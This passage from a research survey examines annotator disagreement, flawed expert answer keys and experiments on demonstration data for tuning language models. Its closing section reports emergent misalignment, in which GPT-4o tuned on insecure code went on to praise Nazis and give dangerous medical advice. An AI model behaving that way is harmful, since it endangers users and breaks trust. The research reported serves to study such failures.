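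Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and can count ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is negative when annotators differ more than randomly paired ratings would. For example, if one doctor rates every answer 4 and another rates every answer 2, they always differ by two points. Two ratings drawn at random from all their ratings would be identical about half the time, so the observed disagreement is about twice the expected disagreement and alpha is about −1.

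For ratings on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It estimates the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the annotators. The ICC is therefore low when annotators disagree, but also when the items are all about equally good.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same comparisons

MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, collected in 2024 for research on which questions to send to people and which to AI. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged every comparison. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalysed the dataset to find out how much the choice of annotators matters. Jha calls the experts screened specialists but doesn't describe the screening.

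The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, so about half of the expert labels depend on a rule for resolving disagreements. To avoid such rules, Jha concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons in which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these. In most of these disagreements, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner, but on about 265 comparisons (9.2% of the 2,885), the groups picked opposite winners.

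The reversal rate for the whole dataset depends heavily on how the analyst treats split votes. If every split counts as a tie, only those same 265 comparisons reverse, or 2.5% of the total. Jha ranked the models with a rule that gave answer A the win whenever either annotator in a split pair had chosen it, and under that rule 29.8% reverse. The groups' labels differed on 48% of comparisons between closely matched models and 51% of those between models of very different quality, so close contests do not explain the disagreement.

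These figures don't prove that experts and crowdworkers have different standards. If 80% of all annotators, expert or not, preferred answer A and 20% preferred B, two randomly drawn pairs of annotators would pick opposite winners in 11% of the cases where each pair was unanimous. MultiPref has only two experts per comparison, so it can't be used to measure how often two pairs of experts would pick opposite winners. Whether or not the standards differ, two annotators are too few to establish which answer a group prefers in a single comparison.

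### Why the ranking of models didn't change

The six models nevertheless ranked in the same order under both sets of labels. Jha found the same in MT-Bench, a second public dataset. There, the test's authors and recruited experts picked opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 comparisons that needed no tie-breaking.

A ranking averages thousands of judgements, so reversals in one direction mostly cancel reversals in the other. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. That is enough to reorder models only if they are close together, and the gaps between adjacent models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha estimated a 38% chance that the closest pair would switch order.

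The gaps between models shrink as more models share the same range of win rates. Assuming even spacing, Jha estimated that a change of annotators would move at least one model 28% of the time in a ranking of six, 86% of the time in a ranking of ten and almost always in a ranking of 20.

The estimate for ten models may be too high. Jha checked the method by resampling the real data, which also moved at least one of the six models 28% of the time. But with the uneven gaps between the real models, the same method predicts a change about 60% of the time. Shrinking the assumed shifts until the method predicts 28% lowers the estimate for ten models to about 25%. The estimate for 20 models is still about 98%, so long rankings probably depend on who did the labelling.

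Training a reward model is different again, because the model learns from individual labels. It also pools similar comparisons, so randomly reversed labels would mostly shrink the gaps between its scores, as the theory predicts. A consistent difference between experts and crowdworkers, however, would carry over into the model. Jha suspects this happens but tested only model judges.

Three open-weight models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google, each judged 2,500 of the comparisons in both orders. All three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts. On all the comparisons, which Jha had chosen in advance as the main test, the differences were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three could be due to chance. The judges were also inconsistent, reversing their verdicts on between 24% and 45% of comparisons when the two answers were swapped. On the comparisons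 where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, the differences were 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points.

Jha suggests, without testing the idea, that these models lean towards crowdworkers' judgements because crowdworkers supplied most of the models' tuning data. Whatever the cause, a developer who reports how often a judge agrees with humans should say whether those humans were experts or crowdworkers.

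### Three psychiatrists, 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) chose to study mental health because expert judgement matters a great deal there and no laboratory test can settle a dispute. They wrote messages from imaginary users about problems such as self-harm, psychosis and addiction, and collected 360 answers from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists, with 4, 8 and 13 years of clinical experience, practised using the rubric together for 90 minutes, then separately rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

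| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
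| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

By the guidelines that Jafari and colleagues followed, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. An alpha below 0.67 is too low to draw conclusions from the data. When one psychiatrist does the rating, all eight factors have an ICC below 0.40 and an alpha below 0.67.

The differences look smaller in rating points. For most kinds of risk, a psychiatrist's rating was about half a point from the average of the three. The answers may also have been too similar to produce a high ICC on the harm factors, where one psychiatrist's average rating was above 4.7 out of 5.

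The psychiatrists differed most on answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations (an average distance of 0.602 points) or supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598), followed by self-harm (0.566). They differed least on answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (0.461), so disagreement was high in some cases where a bad answer could be fatal. The paper's abstract puts suicide and self-harm first, which these figures don't quite support, but the gap between suicide and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder is unlikely to be chance.

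Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists to find out why their ratings differed. The first looked mainly for answers that could hurt someone and was lenient towards those that couldn't, giving an average rating of 4.19. The second cared most about whether the user would seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could drive people away. The third wanted answers to reflect the user's culture and circumstances and gave the lowest ratings, 3.64 on average.

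The psychiatrists' scores differed most on boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer explains the limits of an AI. The third psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, because few of them explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The third psychiatrist's average score was 2.1, and the first's was 3.8.

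Jafari and colleagues conclude that more practice sessions wouldn't resolve such differences, because someone would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. Averaging the ratings doesn't resolve them either, because even a stable average might match no psychiatrist's view of good care. By the standard formula, the average of about nine psychiatrists like these would have an "excellent" ICC across all the factors, but reaching that level on boundaries alone would take 32.

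That is persuasive for the choice between caution and warmth, but less so for boundaries, which produced the most striking numbers. The rubric gives a 2 to an answer with no disclaimer and requires a clear statement of the model's role for a 4, so the third psychiatrist's strict reading is close to the text. A developer could settle this with one more sentence in the guidelines. Whether an AI must keep announcing that it is an AI is hardly a medical question, so in Coyne's terms, the designers or a representative public should decide it.

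The third psychiatrist gave the highest ratings on both harm factors. A 5 on the scale means no foreseeable harm, so this psychiatrist seems to have found the answers safe but inadequate. Jafari and colleagues interpret the ratings as seeing more danger in the answers, which contradicts their scale. No psychiatrist rated an answer twice, so we don't know how much of the disagreement came from each psychiatrist's own inconsistency. All three also trained in the United States, and another three might have disagreed differently.

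### Physicians in HealthBench

HealthBench asked physicians for a narrower judgement, which was whether an answer met a single criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Nearly every case had two graders, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of the decisions were "met", physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, which puts kappa a little under 0.4. Macro-F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme, and a GPT-4.1 judge scored 0.71 against the physicians overall.

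The physicians' disagreements followed a different pattern from the psychiatrists'. Consistent differences between lenient and strict physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the decisions, and the criterion being judged accounted for another 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from how an individual physician judged a specific answer on a specific criterion, or from chance. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Dismissing the strictest physicians would therefore do little to improve agreement.

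An expert's clinical philosophy probably affects answers to yes-or-no criteria less than it affects ratings of empathy on a five-point scale. But clinical philosophy may already have influenced which criteria were included. High agreement on whether an answer recommends a therapist doesn't show that every psychiatrist would have included that criterion in the rubric.

Missing information made disagreement more likely. A separate group of physicians had tagged some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the question was ambiguous or left out relevant context, compared with 13.4% when the medical evidence itself was uncertain and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. This suggests that doctors would be more likely to disagree about an answer to our potassium question if the question left out the patient's kidney function than if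 the research on dosing were inconclusive.

Adding such details is easy and worth doing, but it wouldn't remove most of the disagreement, because these tags explained only about 3% of the variation. Borgohain and Mariathas suspect that much of the rest comes from individual physicians judging inconsistently. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't confirm this.

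When the two physicians in the Japanese study *JHealthBench-L* applied the criteria to the same answers, their total scores differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks. If a developer used one physician's scores as rewards, an answer's reward could change by nearly a quarter of full marks depending on which physician graded it.

### Disagreement that comes from the task

Some disagreement comes from how annotators are asked to judge answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students label 720 pairs of answers in two ways. Each student rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose the better answer in each pair. Agreement on which answer was better was similar for both methods, with a kappa of 0.40 for direct choices and 0.38 for choices inferred from the ratings, although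 developers often assume that direct choices are more reliable.

Only about a quarter of the items that sharply divided the students under one method also did so under the other. A student's direct choice matched the choice implied by their own ratings just 60% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the format of the task than on the item. But ordinary inconsistency could produce much the same result, and the two explanations are hard to separate because the students did each version only once.

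A preference label also forces annotators to choose when they might be happy with either answer. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants, not chosen for expertise, marked each of three answers to a question as acceptable or not. For 79% of the 107 questions, at least two answers had the support of two of the three people who judged them. For example, Malaysia's independence can reasonably be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed, but a project that records a single preferred answer would keep only one of these dates.

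Chua and colleagues interpret the 79% as evidence of different but legitimate cultural perspectives, but the figure alone doesn't establish that. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would still have had two or more winners. The 79% does show that the answers were often all good enough. Two doctors choosing between two good answers about potassium may well disagree without either being mistaken.

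### When the expert's answer is wrong

Researchers can often prove that an answer key is wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of difficult academic questions written by specialists. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites that audit and reports an even larger problem in the exam's physics questions.

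Physics PhD students reviewed the 98 of 202 text-only physics questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They blamed the question or its answer key in 86 cases, the automatic grading in four, and the model in eight. At least 86 of the 202 questions (43%) were defective, and the true share could be higher because nobody reviewed the questions the model had answered correctly at least once.

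Some of the defects were slips. The answer to one question is a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 minus a cosine, neither of which can be negative, yet the official answer was −√2. The author did the algebra correctly but then made an arithmetic mistake, and the right answer was 2 − √2. Other questions left out necessary information. One problem in CritPt, another expert-written physics test, is to find the energy of a magnetic system, but it doesn't specify which of two common conventions to use, and they give answers that differ by a factor of four. The author probably used one convention so often that they didn't think to mention it. Specialists may be more prone to such omissions because they take more for granted.

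The reviewers saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, which may have made them more likely to blame the question. Across four tests, two reviewers independently classified 196 of the cases and disagreed on 28.6% of them. A third reviewer resolved those disagreements.

CMT-Benchmark, a test on the physics of solids and other condensed matter, had a stronger checking procedure. Specialists checked every question, including those the model had answered correctly, and were asked to outline their own approach before reading the official solution. They found faults in 30 of the 50 questions and could repair all but one of those.

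A strong model's answers can now help reveal some of these mistakes. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their answers from theoretical physicists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. It first appeared to have failed several more, but the experts rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. Each time, the corrected answer matched the model's. Chandra and colleagues don't report how many such cases there were.

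This is an efficient way to check expert work, because experts need to re-examine only the answers on which they and the model differ. It misses any mistake that the model shares with the expert, and it doesn't work in subjects where models are still weak, because a disagreement there will usually be the model's mistake.

### What carries over to training data

These audits examined tests, but practice tasks for reinforcement learning also depend on an expert's question and answer, so they can contain any of the faults above. A developer may also check thousands of private tasks less closely than outside physicists check a famous exam. Ansari and colleagues advise developers to expect some errors in their training data and to choose methods that can tolerate them.

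The error rates themselves may not carry over, because difficult tests can accumulate bad questions through selection. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and get 5% of the answers wrong, and a model correctly solves 80% of the questions. If the test's builders keep only the questions where the model's answer differs from the experts', they keep 190 that the experts answered correctly and all 50 that they answered wrongly. Selection alone raises the share of wrong expert answers from 5% to 21%. A developer who selects practice tasks in the same way, because easy tasks teach a model little, would get the same result.

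The damage also depends on whether any of the model's attempts match the wrong key. If none do, every attempt scores zero, so a model trained with Mantravadi and colleagues' method learns nothing and the task wastes computing time. The error is harmful when the model sometimes makes it too, because training then rewards the attempts that contain it. With an ambiguous question, the model learns to guess which convention the question writer prefers, when it would be better to ask which one the user means.

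Disagreement carries over from tests to training data less directly than errors do. Two psychiatrists who differ about suicide risk when they test a model would presumably also differ when they label its training data. But test results are averaged, while training adjusts a model on many separate examples. Training may reduce the differences, or the model may pick up one group's habits. None of these auditors trained a model, so their audits can't show which of these happens.

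## Experiments on written demonstrations

The best-known claim from experiments on demonstrations dates from 2023. It holds that a small set of very good examples is enough.

### A thousand curated examples

For *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations. They took 400 highly rated answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit. They wrote another 200 answers themselves rather than hiring annotators, and adapted 50 examples from an existing dataset. They kept the style of the answers uniform and made the questions as varied as they could.

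Crowdworkers then compared the tuned model, also called LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as the other model's 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF. LIMA tended to beat a version of Alpaca, which was tuned from the same LLaMA model but on 52,000 demonstrations generated by GPT-3.5. Zhou and colleagues inferred that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pre-training, and that tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

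The best evidence in LIMA that a model gains most of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining may be a smaller test. LIMA's training data contained no conversations, and the model often lost track of the discussion after a few turns. Adding 30 example dialogues raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues contain very little knowledge, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

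The comparisons with other models are harder to interpret. People rated LIMA's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, so they preferred GPT-4 in the other 57%. Only the comparison with Alpaca holds the pre-trained model fixed, and even there the datasets differ in answer length as well as in how carefully they were made. LIMA's training answers average about 685 tokens, or roughly 500 words, while Alpaca's average 44 words, so people may have preferred LIMA's answers simply because they were longer.

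Zhou and colleagues also tuned a smaller model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, with and without their quality filters. ChatGPT rated the model's answers half a point higher on a six-point scale when the training data was filtered. Using up to 16 times as much filtered data made no difference. But the filters removed not only badly rated answers but also short ones and ones written in the first person, so the half-point difference could come from length or style.

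Preference comparisons are also a poor test of whether answers are right. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, a reply from 2024, describes two copies of a model, one tuned on LIMA's data and the other on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The second copy was much better at mathematics. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to mathematics problems, it more often preferred the first copy's, many of which were wrong. A thousand general examples can evidently make a model sound competent, but examples of a particular task do more to make it competent at that task.

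Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Emu*, made a similar case for image generators. They pre-trained a model at Meta on 1.1 billion pictures with text, then used automatic filters to cut a huge pool down to 200,000 attractive pictures. Generalist annotators reduced these to 20,000, and specialists who understood photography well picked the final 2,000, judging composition, lighting and colour. After tuning, the model beat the untuned version on visual appeal in 82.9% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 91.2% on another. Dai and colleagues stopped the tuning early, because too many passes over so few pictures narrow the range of things a model can draw. The win rates show that the tuning worked, but not how much the specialists added, because these comparisons did not include a model tuned on the generalists' choices.

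### What expert editing added to Alpaca

Researchers at Huawei used Alpaca's machine-written answers to measure how much human editing helps (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023, *CoachLM*). They drew 6,000 of the 52,000 demonstrations at random and gave them to 17 language experts from a corporate language service, who had backgrounds in translation, editing and technical writing and an average of 11 years of experience. The experts set aside 1,088 examples, including some that were too specialised for them, such as a request for the chords of a musical scale. They found fault with 2,301 of the remaining 4,912 (46.8%) and rewrote those.

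That percentage is not an error rate, because the guidelines told the experts to revise each example until it scored at least 95 out of 100. An answer that was only correct, relevant and complete could score at most 80, and the other 20 points were for richness and a warm tone. In 44% of the revised answers, the main change was to add explanation or cover more angles. Only 6.7%, about 150 answers, mainly needed a factual or arithmetical correction, though the language experts may have missed mistakes that a chemist or a lawyer would have caught.

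Liu and colleagues returned the revised examples to the dataset and tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on all of it. An automatic judge compared the model's answers with reference answers on four tests. With ties counted as half a win, the model's win rate was 1.2 to 4.0 points higher than that of a model tuned on the original data. This is a modest gain for 129 working days, but the experts had changed only 4.4% of the dataset, and the win rate rose steadily as the dataset included more of their revisions.

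A much bigger gain came from automating the experts' work. The researchers trained a second model, CoachLM, on the 700 or so examples that the experts had changed most, and used it to revise nearly all of Alpaca. On one of the tests, a model tuned on the result had a win rate of 67.7%, compared with 48.0% for one tuned on the original data. However, the average answer had grown from 44 words to 143, so length may again be the explanation. The gain also depended on which model did the revising. In a comparison that used all 2,301 expert revisions, a reviser built on plain LLaMA raised the win rate by 1.3 points, while one built on ChatGLM2, which its developers had already tuned with reinforcement learning, raised it by 8.7. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from what ChatGLM2 could already do. Such a reviser can also make false answers worse. One evaluator saw CoachLM elaborate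 on an invented claim as if it were true.

### Training settings and the length of answers

All these comparisons assume that the same dataset would win under slightly different training settings. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025) show in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* that this can be false. They compared LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations with the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca by training Llama-2-7B on each set under 16 combinations of settings. They varied the learning rate, how it decreases during training, the number of examples processed at once, and the number of passes through the data. GPT-4o then judged the models' answers.

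Moon and colleagues list five combinations of settings under which a researcher could report that the Alpaca answers are better, and two that would favour LIMA. The settings alone sometimes made a large difference. When two models were trained on LIMA's examples with different settings, one beat the other by 146 wins to 27.

The best results came from 15 passes through the data, whereas most of the published studies that Moon and colleagues surveyed used three. Many reported differences in "data quality" may therefore arise because the models were not trained for long enough. Moon and colleagues advise researchers to tune the settings for each dataset and then compare the best results. On that comparison, the Alpaca answers arguably did better. This weakens the case that LIMA succeeded because of careful curation, since a machine wrote the Alpaca answers and people selected them only by length.

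Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, asked directly which simple properties of a demonstration predict its usefulness. They tested four:

- its total length
- the length of the answer divided by the length of the prompt
- how many rare words the answer contains
- how closely the answer's meaning matches the prompt's

For each property, researchers sorted a large dataset into low, middle and high groups with equal numbers of tokens and trained a separate model on each group. With two models, of 8 and 9 billion parameters, and two datasets, this took 48 training runs.

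The ratio of answer length to prompt length was the best predictor. A close match in meaning also looked useful at first, but mostly because the best-matched examples often had a high ratio too. Removing the high-ratio examples from one dataset changed the results for matching a great deal, while removing the best-matched examples hardly affected the results for the ratio.

This is partly because a model in this kind of training learns mainly from the answer's tokens. In a group of 900 tokens, the model has 600 answer tokens to learn from if the answers are twice as long as the prompts, but only 300 if the prompts are twice as long as the answers. The datasets also include tasks with one-letter answers, from which the model can learn little.

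Necula and colleagues ran each experiment once, on a tenth of the data, and relied mostly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a set of held-out answers. Perplexity is a questionable guide to quality, since Zhou and colleagues saw LIMA's answers improve while its perplexity got worse. Scores from a model judge separated the groups much less clearly than perplexity did. None of the four properties concerns whether an answer is true, so a developer who selected data by the best of them would keep a long, wrong answer about potassium and discard a short, correct one.

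### Fifty solutions by competition mathematicians

Before they answer, reasoning models write out a long chain of working in which they try ideas, check them and backtrack. Human expertise ought to count for a lot in writing demonstrations of this kind. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA tested whether people could write working that would turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model.

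Their annotators were volunteers who had all competed in mathematics and were now students, professors and engineers. They solved 50 problems of the standard set in American high-school competitions, and went back to their solutions three times:

1. In the first version, they recorded their thinking in as much detail as they could, with instructions not to copy the style of reasoning models.
2. In the second, they divided each solution into phases with headings, including one for the moment when an approach fails.
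3. In the third, they added a phase near the start in which they tried simple special cases, as a teacher might suggest to a pupil.
4. In the fourth, they put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them. People usually write up a solution after finding it, so they tend to state the conclusion before the steps that led to it.

For comparison, the researchers had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, solve the same problems 512 times each, and picked one correct solution per problem. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an untuned model from the same family, on each set of 50 solutions. They then tested each copy on 256 competition problems, with 64 attempts per problem.

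| Training data (50 solutions each) | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human, version 1 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, version 2 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human, version 3 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human, version 4 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Version 4 after editing by a language model | 7.8–10.0% | 15.6–18.0% |
| Reasoning model, correct answers | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Reasoning model, wrong answers | 21.2% | 33.6% |
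| No training, 20 examples in the prompt | 5.4% | 13.3% |

After training on the human solutions, the model performed about as well as it would have with some examples in its prompt, and three rounds of improvements to the solutions by skilled people didn't help. Length can't explain why the reasoning model's solutions worked better, because they averaged about 3,400 tokens and the human ones around 2,700 to 3,200. Errors can't explain it either, since training on 50 of the reasoning model's solutions with wrong final answers worked as well as training on 50 with right ones.

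Du and colleagues investigated what made the model-written solutions effective. They removed phrases such as "but wait", which many people associate with reasoning models, and accuracy barely changed, at 18.7%. Changing the difficulty of the problems made little difference, and neither did using five solutions to each of ten problems instead of one to each of 50. Longer solutions helped slightly. The researchers suspect that the reasoning model's solutions share a consistent structure, while the human ones varied because several people wrote them. Editing the human solutions with a language model made them more uniform and raised accuracy, but nobody tested having one person write all 50.

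The experiment has other limits. Smaller models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, gained nothing even from the reasoning model's solutions. The researchers also used the same training settings for every dataset, so Moon and colleagues' objection applies. Other settings might have narrowed the gap, but they would have had to make a large difference to close it, because every set of the reasoning model's solutions beat every set of human ones by a wide margin.

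### Wrong solutions that beat correct ones

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, studied the same puzzle with smaller models and larger datasets. They took existing datasets of mathematics and programming problems with human-written solutions, and had a stronger model, Gemma-2-27B, write many solutions to the same problems. They then sorted the model's solutions by whether the final answer was right.

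On school mathematics, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 29% after training on human solutions, 38% after training on the stronger model's correct solutions, and 40% after training on its wrong ones. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 39%, 58% and 59%. On harder mathematics and on programming, training on the wrong solutions again produced higher scores than training on human ones, though by a smaller margin, and training on correct model-written solutions produced the highest. All of these scores are inflated because they are the best each model reached at any point in training.

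A "wrong" solution here is one with a wrong final answer, even if its other steps are sound. The researchers read ten of Gemma's wrong solutions and found that six had only minor problems, such as an arithmetic slip. Of ten solutions with right answers, four had fundamental flaws. A model that learns from a "wrong" solution may therefore be copying mostly sound steps.

Chandra and colleagues tested how far this tolerance goes by having Gemma write solutions that were bad throughout, with made-up formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with correct model-written solutions in different proportions and trained the 2-billion-parameter model on the harder mathematics problems. It scored 23% with no bad solutions and 18% when a quarter were bad, still above the 17% it scored after training on human solutions. It scored 14% when half were bad and 8% when all were. Correctness therefore matters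 when the solutions come from one source. On a number puzzle that requires an exact sequence of operations, the same model scored 36% after training on correct solutions and only 16% after training on wrong ones.

### Closeness to the model's own writing

Chandra and colleagues think the human solutions did badly because they were too unlike anything the model would write. At the start of training, the small Gemma model's average loss per token was 0.86 on the human solutions and about 0.57 on the stronger model's. These losses correspond to giving a typical token a probability of about 42% in a human solution and 57% in a model-written one.

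If a person skips a step or phrases it in an unusual way, that could plausibly affect learning. Training changes the model most on the tokens to which it gives the lowest probability, so much of the change would go into copying the phrasing and less into learning the mathematics.

To test the idea, the researchers had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions without adding anything. Accuracy on the harder mathematics rose from 17% to 20% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 30% to 37% for the 9-billion-parameter model, which was the larger model's best result with any dataset. Paraphrasing also helped all three models tested on programming. This suggests that it is practical for an expert to supply the content and a model to rewrite it.

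Closeness to the model's own writing doesn't fully explain the results, though. The paraphrases were only slightly more predictable than the originals, with perplexity falling from 4.00 to 3.87, so they may have helped in some other way, such as by making the steps clearer. The solutions that were bad throughout were as close to the model's own writing as the good ones, with a starting loss of 0.59, but they did much more harm than human solutions.

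A more recent experiment gave mixed results on whether a model learns better from reasoning in its own family's style. Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 coding examples with answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. Replacing Fable's reasoning with reasoning in the style of the Qwen family, while keeping the answers, raised scores from 64.6% to 68.3% on one coding test and from 52.4% to 59.5% on another. But training on reasoning and answers from Qwen3.8-Max, a strong model in the same family, gave scores of only 47.0% and 24.6%. The evidence is weak because Wang ran each version only once and has a data service built on the method, and because the score of the model trained on Fable's own reasoning fell from 66.5% to 33.5% partway through training before recovering.

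The value of a dataset also depends on what the model can already do. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained several reasoning models on the same 1,000 carefully chosen, model-written solutions. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 51.6% to 57.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model, but fell from 59.3% to 51.4% for a smaller model that had started with a higher score.

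Experts still have reason to write demonstrations despite these results. The experiments cover mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, and mostly use small models. The human solutions in *Shape of Thought* came from existing collections and were not written to train these models. Most importantly, the model-written solutions were good because the models that wrote them had already acquired the skill in earlier training. In a subject that no available model has mastered, demonstrations would have to come from people.

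### Facts the model doesn't know

A demonstration can also be a poor match for a model because it contains true facts that the model doesn't know. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues at the Technion and Google tested Schulman's argument about such facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*.

The researchers first tested which facts their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could already give correctly. They put each factual question to it in ten different prompts and collected 170 answers. If none was right, they classed the fact as unknown, as with Benedict's location in Hubbard County. The model got other facts right only sometimes. When asked for the capital of Toledo District, for example, it sometimes gave the correct answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes Belmopan. The researchers then tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown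 facts, and tested them on questions outside the training data.

The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones. If training stopped after five to ten passes, when performance was at its best, they had learned few of the unknown facts, and those facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes they had learned all of them, and their other answers were worse. Accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% when half the dataset was unknown facts. When the dataset contained only unknown facts, accuracy on questions the model had always answered correctly before tuning fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end.

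Gekhman and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* is the share of the whole dataset made up of known examples that the model has learned so far, and *u* is the same for unknown examples. If half of a dataset is unknown, learning that half therefore lowers the score by about four points, which matches the fall above. A similar formula holds for kinds of question that the training data didn't contain. For instance, learning where unfamiliar places are made the model worse at naming the founders of organisations. This fits Schulman's idea that the model picks up a general habit of answering without a basis.

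The most useful demonstrations were of facts that the model sometimes got right. A copy tuned on these scored 43.6%, while one tuned only on facts that the model always got right scored 40.5%.

The researchers also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The tuned model then answered only 59% of the test questions but got 62% of those right, and its accuracy on the questions it answered no longer fell with further training. As a share of all questions, its correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, while its wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

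This result came from a single model answering short questions, but other studies report similar findings. *FLAME* (2024) reports that a model became much less factual after training on answers from a model with access to outside information, and more factual after training on a selection of its own answers. It warns that high-quality human answers can also make a model less factual. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found the effect for single claims within ordinary instruction data. The 2026 paper treats several of the proposed remedies as ways of approaching the goal of tuning a model only on what it knows.

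Researchers still disagree about why tuning on new facts makes models hallucinate. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model's accuracy on familiar facts outside the training data peaked at 93% and then dropped by about 15 points as it learned new facts. When the researchers left the new facts out, accuracy stayed level. They interpret the drop as forgetting, meaning that storing new facts disturbs old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* describes earlier work that supports a different explanation, that models learn a habit of guessing. In that work, models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers to unfamiliar questions in their training data. Both processes could well be involved. The cause matters because examples of "I don't know" address a habit of guessing, while forgetting calls for limits on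 how much tuning can change what the model has stored.

Removing every fact that the model lacks from the specialists' demonstrations would discard much of the rare knowledge they were hired for, but keeping those facts risks damaging what the model already knows. It is probably safer for a developer to supply such facts in pre-training, or as reference text in the prompt, and to have the specialists demonstrate how to use them.

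## Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Training a model on wrong answers in one subject can also damage its behaviour on others. Jan Betley and colleagues found this early in 2025 when they tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this spread of harmful behaviour to unrelated prompts emergent misalignment. If ordinary annotation mistakes had the same effect, a few careless specialists could make a model behave badly on every subject.

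### Wrong answers in eight fields

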